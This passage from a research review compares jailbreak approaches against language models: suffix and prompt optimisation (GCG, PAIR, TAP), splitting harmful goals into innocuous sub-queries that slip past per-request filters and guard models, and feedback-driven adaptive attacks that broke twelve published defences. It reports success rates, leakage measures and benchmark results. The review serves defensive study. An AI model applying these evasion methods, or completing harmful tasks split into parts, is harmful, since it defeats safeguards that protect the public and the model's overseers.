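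Ball and colleagues used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small models. Suffixes that pushed a model's activations further from its refusal direction were more likely to work on requests other than the one they were made for. Requests that activated the refusal direction less without a suffix were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would work on both, and some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others.

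Transfer between models may have a related cause. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a prompt is more likely to work on a second model if it is a strong jailbreak on the first and the two models represent text in similar ways. It also warns that weak judges greatly overstate how often prompts transfer.

Jailbreak prompts seem to transfer better from a well-defended model to a less defended one than in the other direction. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on the less resistant Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Xu and colleagues found something similar with PAIR, whose readable prompts succeeded on average 1.34 times as often on new models as on the models they were written for. They suspect that the original models had stronger safety training. Attackers usually want to transfer prompts the other way,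 from an open model to a better-defended closed one.

Later results on transferring GCG attacks from open models to closed ones are mostly poor. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* found that GCG suffixes did not transfer reliably, especially between models trained on human preferences. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on one open model and tested them on another that stood in for a closed model. The success rate rose quickly to 15%, then stopped rising despite further optimisation. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GCG attacks from open models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for TAP. That test involved prompt injection, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, but it gives little reason to expect GCG to transfer well to a leading closed model.

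### How the older methods fare on recent models

GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer all appeared in 2023, and their best-known success rates were measured on models of that time. Xu and colleagues found that GPTFuzzer succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PAIR's success rates on the same models were 67.5% and 14%, respectively. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and also found that success rates were generally lower on newer ones. Age isn't the only factor, though, since Xu and colleagues' highest figure for PAIR was 80%, on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025.

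GCG's record is particularly hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 58% on the old Vicuna-7B but only 3% on Qwen2.5-7B. Ehghaghi and colleagues reached 73% on the same Qwen model, with different goals and a different judge. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* showed with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that the method can still work on newer open models. When GCG fails, it may fail because the suffix leaves the model's internal refusal signals largely intact, a pattern that *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reported.

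Training a model to resist readable attacks doesn't necessarily protect it from gibberish. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training cut PAIR's success rate within ten steps from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. They think this is because the training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes.

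Franco provides the most recent results for closed models. In these tests, an attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. This test was much stricter than the scorer that guided the attacks. The five judges rejected about 85% of the successes that the scorer had credited to PAIR against Claude Opus 4.8.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
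|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row counts every attempt separately, and Franco tried six disguises on each goal. But even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 involved different goals, the disguises would have worked on only about 1% of goals. PAIR's tests covered only some of the goals, so its figures aren't directly comparable with TAP's.

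Search clearly mattered with Fable 5, where TAP succeeded twelve times as often as a single persuasive rewrite. With Fable 5.1, search added only about one percentage point. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the difference may not come entirely from the target. With both targets, about half of TAP's successes came at the first step. Automated attacks therefore still work on recent models, but often because one of the first few rewrites happens to succeed rather than because the program has gradually improved a bad prompt.

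### The goal is still in the prompt

The main objection to this view is that a prompt must convey the whole harmful goal for a single reply to achieve it. An attacker can put the request in a story or translate it into another language, but the target model must still be able to infer what is being requested. A guardrail that understands text as well as the target model should be able to infer it too.

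Franco's successful attacks fit this argument because they changed how the request was framed but not what it asked for. A filter that looks for suspicious words or odd characters could easily miss them, so Franco recommends defences that consider meaning and context. The argument is weaker when the guardrail is much less capable than the target model, since a disguise might fool the guardrail but not the target.

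Xu and colleagues report that LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, reduced the success of one attack by at least 99% on two target models. That attack tunes prompts using a model's probabilities. LlamaGuard reduced PAIR's success by only 25% on one of the target models and not at all on the other. A detector that examined internal activations instead of text reduced PAIR's success by at least 96% on both. PAIR's prompts therefore left signs of an attack, but a filter that read only the text often missed them.

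Supporters of the search view reply that an attacker can search for a prompt that gets past both the filter and the target model. This search is harder because fewer prompts pass both, and because a filter that only blocks or allows doesn't show the attacker how close a blocked prompt came to passing. A prompt that passes still contains the request, so a better filter or a person reviewing the account could find it later. The attacker can avoid this only by never asking for the whole answer in one prompt.

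## The view that splitting the goal matters most

Safety training and guardrails mostly assess one request at a time, but a set of requests can be harmful even when each one is acceptable. In the city example, a filter should not block any single answer about the place, but someone who collects enough answers will know which city it is.

People who see splitting as the main threat argue that better refusals can't stop it. Developers can respond to prompt optimisation by training models to recognise more disguised versions of a harmful request, but a well-split goal contains no request that the model ought to refuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) concludes that even a perfectly aligned model could enable harm without producing a harmful output.

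Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early version of this argument. They treat a filter as a rule that passes any text in a permitted set and replaces everything else. The trouble is that a forbidden text $w$ may consist of permitted pieces $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that joins them:

$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\})$$

If the attacker asks for each piece in a separate conversation, the filter never has access to the other pieces or to how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. They note that Isaac Asimov found much the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several robots could still poison someone if each carried out one innocent-looking step.

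A model may also lack the context to judge a request correctly. A question about a city's trams reads the same whether it comes from a tourist or from someone trying to identify the office. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that developers can't leave judgments about misuse to the model, because an attacker can withhold the context.

Attackers have already split goals in real attacks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers broke a complex cyberattack into subtasks for the company's coding agent.

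### What counts as a decomposition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define decomposition with two conditions. For a harmful goal $h$ and sub-queries $q_1, \dots, q_k$,

$$\bigcup_{i} q_i \models h \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $\models$ means "is enough to achieve". The sub-queries together achieve the goal, and none of them does so alone. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions about the secret city meet both conditions. A list that includes "Which city is it?" fails the second.

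The definition doesn't require each sub-query to look harmless. For example, the first half of the city's name doesn't always identify the city, but a developer would still want the assistant to refuse a request for it. The definition also doesn't specify when the attacker chooses the sub-queries, so it covers adaptive search as well as static decomposition. Most of the argument for splitting therefore supports both families equally.

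Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a small result showing that it isn't enough to check the parts separately. In one example, a travel system can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa clearance. If booking were forbidden, a component that only finds prices and one that only checks visas would each pass a safety check, but together they could make the booking. Spera concedes that the mathematics is old, but found that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks had at least one such joint requirement. These requirements are evidently common in ordinary work, though we can't infer from this how many harmful goals have them.

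### A guarded model and a weak one

Someone or something has to put the parts together. Jones and colleagues point out that many harmful goals mix hard but harmless work with easy but harmful work. A leading model can do the hard work but refuses the harmful work, so an attacker with access to both models can give the harmful work to a weak model, which will attempt anything but fails at hard tasks. In the city example, the guarded assistant would answer questions about the coast and the trams, and the weak model would compare the answers with the list and name the city.

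This arrangement lets the attacker achieve more goals, because not every part has to look harmless. The attacker can give the openly harmful parts to the weak model, which no provider monitors.

In the formal version, the attacker has a set of models. At each turn, the attacker looks at everything produced so far, picks a model and sends it a prompt. The attack succeeds if some output passes a fixed test within a limited number of turns. Jones and colleagues also assume that the attacker couldn't produce the result alone.

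The test used 300 programming tasks whose goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. The guarded model did the demanding, harmless part of each task and the weak model did the rest. GPT-4 judged the results. For comparison, each model also attempted the tasks alone, first whole and then split into the two parts. The second comparison matters because splitting a task can make it easier even for a single model. The table shows the better of the weak model's two solo results, and the last column gives the misuse uplift, which is the gain from the guarded model's help.

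| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, scored 0% alone because it nearly always refused. Its help improved Llama 2 70B the most, since that model could use the harmless part but could rarely write it. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B did about equally well alone, but one gained four times as much as the other. The uplift therefore depends on both what the weak model lacks and how well it uses the help it receives.

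Some goals can't obviously be divided into parts. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model invent three harmless tasks related to the goal, got the guarded model to solve them, and gave the solutions back to the weak model as worked examples. On 130 hacking tasks, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%. This isn't quite a decomposition under the definition above, because the three solutions don't add up to the goal and the weak model still has to work out the rest from the examples. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) finds that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers can also improve its performance on harmful tasks.

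Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both kinds of model improved, because stronger models usually made stronger pairs in their tests. But they made little effort to jailbreak the guarded models, and acknowledge that a good jailbreak might have done better on some tasks. Their results show that splitting can work without a jailbreak, but not that it works better than one.

### Leakage as a change in belief

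When the attacker wants knowledge rather than a finished product, researchers can measure what each answer adds to that knowledge. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary succeeds when the target model produces a forbidden output, which is how most jailbreak tests define success. An inferential adversary succeeds by becoming more confident of the forbidden answer, even if the target model's replies are all harmless in themselves.

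Suppose that a question has one correct answer, and that the attacker gives it probability $p_{\text{before}}$ before the attack and $p_{\text{after}}$ afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

$$L = p_{\text{after}} \, \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief has grown. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The logarithm is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold, but the second is far more dangerous because the attacker ends up nearly sure. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief gives a leakage of about 0.03 for the first rise and 2.85 for the second.

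In the city example, the attacker starts with 1,024 equally likely cities. If each question splits the remaining cities evenly, each answer halves the list and so gives one bit of information.

| Answers | Cities left | Belief in the right city | Bits gained | Leakage $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.6% | 4 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 2 | 50% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

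The fourth and tenth answers give the same amount of information in bits, but more than half of the leakage comes with the tenth. A reviewer who read only the last exchange would see an ordinary question about a place and have no reason to think it mattered more than the first.

An uneven split gives less information. Asking about the hemisphere would give only 0.47 bits on average if 90% of the cities were in the northern one. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum number of queries from figures like this. To identify one of $K$ possible answers with an error rate of at most $\delta$, when each reply gives $I$ bits on average, an attacker needs at least

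$$N \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

queries. For the 1,024 cities with no errors allowed, this gives at least nine queries at one bit each and at least 20 at 0.47 bits. The true minimum in the first case is ten, so the formula is slightly loose. It still shows what a provider gains from vaguer answers, since halving the information in each reply doubles the minimum.

Glukhov and colleagues tested their theory with 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, all of which safety filters flagged as dangerous. A small attacking model wrote sub-questions, sent them to a larger guarded model and used the replies to choose an option. The researchers measured how much the attacking model had learned by comparing the probabilities it gave to the options before and after the attack. Across the guarded models they tested, splitting the goal leaked more information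 than PAIR did.

In the preprint of the same paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) also counted how often a filter flagged an exchange. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting leaked 0.95 on the biology questions and PAIR leaked 0.43. The filter flagged splitting 0.34 times per attack and PAIR 1.15 times. A typical attack had about six exchanges. Splitting's advantage in leakage was smaller on the chemistry questions, at 0.48 against 0.32, and could have been due to chance.

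This is good evidence for splitting, but not specifically for static decomposition. The attacking model can write its sub-questions in several rounds, receiving the answers from each round before it writes the next. With more than one round, the attack is a form of adaptive search that differs from PAIR mainly in splitting the goal. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to PAIR, which had to get a direct answer to a question that the filters were likely to block.

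### The cost of limiting leakage

A provider could respond by limiting what each answer leaks. Suppose a mechanism guarantees that no single exchange leaks more than $\varepsilon$ on average, whichever question the attacker asks. If the attacker uses a new conversation for each question, the mechanism can't take earlier answers into account. Glukhov and colleagues show that the total leakage over $k$ exchanges is then at most

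$$k\varepsilon + D$$

where $D$ covers what the answers reveal in combination but not separately. For example, one answer might say that the new office is 300 kilometres from the company's factory, and another might say where the factory is. Either answer alone tells the attacker almost nothing about the city, but together they narrow it down to a circle on the map. If every answer follows directly from a single fact that the target model knows, as with the yes-or-no questions about the city, Glukhov and colleagues take $D$ to be zero and the leaks simply add up.

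The provider also has to set $\varepsilon$ with well-informed attackers in mind. For an attacker with all 1,024 cities still on the list, the first answer leaks only 0.002 by this measure. Multiplying that by ten gives 0.02, but the real total after ten answers is 10. For an attacker who has already narrowed the list to two cities, a single answer leaks 1, and multiplying that by ten gives the correct total of 10. The provider can't tell which attacker is asking, so it has to assume the better-informed one.

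The preprint describes one mechanism that would keep to such a limit. It returns the model's real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. The value of $t$ is the permitted leakage divided by the worst leakage that an unprotected answer could cause:

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\text{worst}}},\, 1\right)$$

Suppose the provider wants total leakage of no more than 1 over ten questions about the city. It can allow 0.1 per question, and since the worst answer leaks 1, it must set $t$ to 0.1. Nine questions in ten would get a blank reply. If blank replies are useless to honest users, the service would be a tenth as useful to them as before. The provider would have to answer only one question in a hundred to allow for an attacker who can ask 100 questions.

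The provider could apply the mechanism only to questions that bear on the secret, but those questions are hard to recognise because each one looks ordinary.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism, including cleverer ones that might reduce the loss to honest users. An honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answer makes the attacker more confident of something harmless. If a mechanism protects the office's location, someone planning a holiday in Peru would lose little, but an employee wondering whether to move house would lose a great deal, because they need to know that location.

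Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Organisations once protected people in published datasets by removing their names, until researchers identified individuals from unusual combinations of other details. Differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to data or to query results, was a response to that failure. The comparison explains the problem well but gives less reason to expect a similar remedy to work. Noise barely changes an average over a million people, whereas a chatbot user usually wants one particular answer and needs it to be right.

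These results apply to mechanisms that handle each exchange separately. A monitor that links a user's questions could limit the total directly without affecting most users.

### DecompBench

Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench to test splitting on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as databases, email and file storage. An agent's subtasks change things in the world instead of only supplying facts. As a harmless analogy, an office agent told never to organise surprise parties might refuse to plan one, but still look up a birthday, book a room and order a cake for a user who asked for these separately.

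The benchmark has 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft and financial crime. Kothamasu and colleagues wrote 101 templates by hand, each of them a map of the steps and the order in which they depend on one another, and generated the tasks from these. They built the tasks to meet four criteria:

- The whole task is harmful.
- Completing it takes several steps that depend on one another.
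- Each step is harmless when considered alone.
- The whole task is too difficult for a weak model without safeguards.

GPT-4o then split each task into an average of six subtasks. It wrote the full sequence before the agent started work, so the experiment tests static decomposition alone. The agent received each subtask in a new conversation, but the results of earlier subtasks stayed in its files and databases.

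Three guard models, including a version of LlamaGuard, checked the subtasks one at a time and classified about 97% of them as benign. People who checked a sample agreed with the guard models at least 94% of the time. Because each task has several subtasks, the remaining 3% can affect a larger share of tasks. If the flags fell at random, about 83% of six-part tasks would pass with no flags ($0.97^6 \approx 0.83$), and the other 17% would have at least one.

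Seven agents attempted each task, first as a whole and then split into parts. The table lists Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, separately because it behaved differently from the other six, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully achieved, six agents | 2.8% or less | 42.7–68.3% |
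| Fully achieved, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The fall in refusals is large even though a split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake using the tools. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent.

The rise in success is harder to interpret because splitting makes tasks easier as well as less suspicious. Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted about three quarters of the whole tasks but achieved only 15.7% of them, so most of its failures came from difficulty rather than refusal. Its success rate doubled when it received the same tasks in smaller steps. The other agents' gains probably combine both effects.

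That raises a doubt about uplift. To check the fourth criterion, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model modified not to refuse. It never refused, but it didn't complete any of the tasks. They didn't give it the split tasks, though, and if it could have completed some of those, the attacker wouldn't have needed a guarded agent for them. Jones and colleagues ran that comparison, and DecompBench would be more convincing with it.

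DecompBench also gives some reason to doubt the prediction that stronger models will make splitting more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the runs and attributed this to overthinking. If they are right, the stronger models' lower success has little to do with safety, and later versions could easily lose the protection it provides.

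### Goals that don't split and parts that don't fit

DecompBench can't show how many harmful goals an attacker could split, because it contains only goals designed to be split. Kothamasu and colleagues suspect that many tasks in older benchmarks don't divide cleanly and that some of their parts still reveal the harmful purpose. They ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, which takes existing harmful requests and spreads them over several messages. The agents refused 7.4% to 24.4% of those tasks, compared with 1.8% to 6.2% of the split tasks in DecompBench. The higher refusal rates are consistent with their suspicion, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

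Some goals depend on one part that is as sensitive as the whole. Suppose a restaurant's assistant must not reveal the recipe for the house sauce, which differs from every other restaurant's version only by one added spice. Ordinary cookery questions would get the attacker everything except the spice. Any complete set of sub-queries has to extract that too, and if the assistant refuses to discuss it even indirectly, splitting the goal leaves the attacker with a smaller question that the assistant still won't answer. The attacker might then use prompt optimisation on that question, so the two approaches can be combined.

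An attacker can also split a goal so finely that the parts are useless. Glukhov and colleagues give an extreme example in *LLM Censorship*. Any forbidden text consists of letters, and every model will supply letters, but an attacker who knows which letters to ask for and in what order must already have the text. The target model helps only if the attacker knows how the parts fit together without knowing what they contain. This is true much more often for some goals than for others.

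Then the attacker has to combine the answers correctly. Even with help from Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 13B completed only 4% of the programming tasks. The weaker pairs in those tests had good answers to work with, so they probably failed at combining them.

Errors in the answers make the attack harder. If each of ten answers about the city has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60% ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). With exactly ten questions, every possible pattern of answers matches some city on the list, so a single wrong answer would lead the attacker to the wrong city without producing a contradiction. Extra questions could expose the mistake, but an attacker who chose every question in advance couldn't follow up on the answer that looked wrong.

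## The view that feedback matters most

An attacker who reads each answer before asking the next question can check an answer that looks wrong, abandon a line of questions that isn't working, or reword a message that the assistant declined. Some security researchers think this ability to learn from failure is what makes an attacker dangerous, whether the attacker is looking for one prompt or collecting pieces of an answer. On this view, PAIR, Crescendo and adaptive search belong in the same group, and a reused template or a fixed list of sub-queries is a smaller threat.

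The argument starts from how developers test their defences. Suppose the developer of the city assistant collects 100 messages that once got it to name the city, and trains it until their success rate falls to 0%. This shows only that the assistant resists those 100 messages, and a real attacker who finds that they no longer work will write new ones. Nasr and colleagues go further, saying that defences with near-zero success rates on public lists of attacks are often among the easiest to break with new ones.

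Single attempts also say little about an attacker who improves. If $p_t$ is the chance that try $t$ succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of success within $K$ tries is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{K}(1-p_t)$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed within 20 tries about 18% of the time. Suppose a second attacker also starts at 1% but learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point, so that the chance is 2% on the second try and 20% on the twentieth. This attacker will succeed within 20 tries about 90% of the time. A test that allowed only one try would score both attackers at 1%.

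### How a search uses feedback

Every feedback-driven search repeats the same few steps. The attacker starts with a state, $s$, which is everything they have learned so far, and uses it to choose a query, $q$. The target model, $M$, returns a reply, $y$. The attacker evaluates the reply, which gives a result, $r$, and then updates the state:

$$q_t = \pi(s_{t-1}), \quad y_t = M(q_t), \quad r_t = E(q_t, y_t), \quad s_t = U(s_{t-1}, q_t, y_t, r_t)$$

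Here $\pi$ is the attacker's rule for choosing a query, $E$ is the evaluation and $U$ is the update.

In the city example, the state is the list of cities not yet ruled out, plus any topics the assistant won't discuss. The hard part is deciding when to change direction. Suppose the attacker's first four questions about climate each halved the list, but the next two removed hardly any cities. The attacker could ask about climate again or switch to transport, which might work better or worse. An attacker who always follows the line that has worked best so far can get stuck, but constant switching wastes questions. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

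Nasr and colleagues used a search program that kept the best prompts of several different kinds, so that one early success couldn't crowd out the rest. In a few settings it worked better than a simpler program they also tried, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm has much effect. If they are right, a developer gains little by defending against one particular search method.

### What a reply can teach

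The least useful feedback is whether the attack succeeded. If 99 messages in 100 fail, another failure provides only about 0.014 bits of information ($-\log_2 0.99$). A yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely provides a full bit, about 70 times as much. Nasr and colleagues found that their search program could not detect progress from a simple record of success or failure, so its search was close to random guessing.

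A graded score is much more helpful. Suppose a judge rates each reply from 1 to 10 by how close the assistant came to naming the city. A flat refusal gets 1, and a reply that declines to name the city but calls it a lovely place in South America gets 6. An attacker who saw only the scores would know which message to build on, and could keep improving the prompt without learning anything about the city, not even that it is in South America.

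An attacker who reads the reply itself can rule out every city outside South America. Adaptive search depends on this feedback, because the attacker learns from it about the subject as well as the assistant's defences. PAIR's attacking model also uses the replies, but only to improve its prompt.

Ordinary users of a closed model see its replies but no score, so an attacker who wants a score has to supply a judge to produce one. A poor judge can misdirect the search. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attack program had to make a model produce a certain phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times in the prompt, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repetitions. The score therefore gave almost no information about whether the defence worked.

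### Twelve defences tested again

The best-known evidence for this view comes from the same paper, in which Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the group chose the methods that seemed most likely to work from evolutionary search, GCG, human attackers and reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for high scores. The group checked all the successful attacks by hand.

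The table shows the highest success rate that an automated attack reached against each defence.

| Defence | Approach | Tested against | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on examples of attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat trusted text | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
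| MetaSecAlign | Trains on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter inputs | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether text disrupts a hidden test task | Prompt injection | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 95% |

With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

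These results show that the original tests were far too easy, but they are weaker evidence that feedback matters most. Only two of the twelve defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, and the new attacks had advantages besides feedback. The reinforcement-learning attackers received the methods section of each defence's paper. Against RPO and Circuit Breakers, their score depended partly on the target model's probabilities, which many closed products don't reveal. The attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score.

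The reinforcement-learning method also made 160 attempts on each test item, in 32 sessions of five, so repetition alone could account for some of its successes.

The attacks on Data Sentinel developed in a way that plain repetition wouldn't produce, which is better evidence of learning. The program's early attempts all scored badly. Midway through training, a few partly worked, and the program quickly refined them into an attack that exploited specific details of the defence.

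Two other results help to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of knowing the defence. Evolutionary search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. The group also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The group did not tell participants which defences were in place, or whether there were any, but they could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. Together they beat every defence. On a subset of the tasks, evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and people 100%, although this compares one program with the combined efforts of all the participants.

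These attacks support the claim that feedback helps an attacker find a prompt. But none of them splits a harmful goal into sub-queries, so they don't show that adaptive search beats static decomposition.

### Tests of leading models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests products with several layers of protection, often in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was small in these cases.

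The same report gives more detail on what appear to be the two models that took Davies's team 10 minutes and over seven hours. On the older model, the testers used a publicly known weakness and got answers to 98% of requests about biological misuse. On the newer one, they had to develop a new attack, which worked on 89%. A test using only known attacks would have exposed the older model but would probably have made the newer one look secure.

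AISI attributes such improvements mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Developers therefore can't count on more capable models to be much harder to jailbreak.

Newer results are mixed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Its testers then spent six hours developing a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed its safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the verified, high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks from its other outside tests. Because this test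 used a fixed set of existing jailbreaks, it can't show whether six more hours of work would have produced another.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5 better show how much a defence can slow an attacker who learns. According to SC Media, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task when testers made no special effort to evade them. Anthropic then used an automated attacker that could continue for 400 turns and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. This attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones in its production system. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1.

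*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reaches a similarly favourable conclusion, reporting no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. But the leaderboard leaves out dynamic attacks, so a search that adapts to the model's responses might cost less.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for both kinds of attack, one using a fixed set of prompts and the other using attackers that change strategy over several turns. In the second test, when attackers get $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is much stricter than an average refusal rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, Astra would withstand ten attempts in a row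 only 41% of the time.

Astra did better than earlier models on both the fixed and the adaptive tests. The fixed comparison is biased in its favour, because other models had written those prompts specifically to jailbreak its predecessors. The adaptive result is more convincing, because the attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used to train Astra, and the test left out the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the finished product.

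### The price of learning from failure

Critics reply that an attacker who learns from failure must first make failed attempts, each of which uses up a query and leaves a record, and the provider can cut the attacker off. In the earlier calculation, the attacker who improved by one percentage point each time had a 90% chance of success within 20 tries. If the provider suspends the account after five tries, the chance is only about 14%, because the attacker loses the later tries, which are more likely to succeed.

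A banned attacker still knows what they learned from earlier attempts. If the same attacker can open four accounts and make five tries with each, the chance of success is 90% again, unless the provider links the accounts or changes its defences in the meantime. Rate limits only slow the attacker down. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that seem risky. That may also make the attacker's earlier results a poor guide to what the model will do next.

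Some searches need far too many queries for an ordinary account. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each, or 256,000 in total. An attacker can run it on an open model instead, but then the result has to work on the closed one. Adaptive search can need far fewer. The attacker in the city example might need only about ten queries, and the assistant might answer all of them. The objection about failures is therefore much stronger against prompt optimisation than against adaptive search.

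With few queries, feedback may not help at all. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared PAIR with a program that picked disguises at random, allowing each ten queries on nine open models. The random program's success rate was at least eight percentage points higher on three models, and PAIR's was at least three points higher on another three. On the other three, the two were within a point of each other. On one version of Tulu 3, the random disguises succeeded 90% of the time and PAIR 79%. PAIR used a small attacking model, and a better one might have learned faster.

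Critics also doubt that we can learn much about typical attackers from expert teams. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues answer that real attackers have limited budgets and look for a good return, so a defence may protect a model by making attacks expensive as well as by making them fail. AISI's experts took seven hours to develop one attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one.

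But a novice doesn't have to repeat the experts' search if someone publishes the result, as had already happened with the older model in AISI's comparison. Fixed tests are therefore useful, since a developer can run every known jailbreak against each new version. OpenAI does this, and also has a team available around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks. Developers learn from failed defences, as attackers do from failed prompts. Davies says that over two years of testing, the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks in response to each improvement in the defences.

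## What happens when a step is refused

Wei and colleagues argue that one refusal is enough to defeat a fixed list of sub-queries. Whether they are right depends largely on how the parts of the goal fit together. If each step needs the result of the one before, a refusal stops everything after it, but if each answer narrows the possibilities by itself, a refusal only makes the conclusion less certain.

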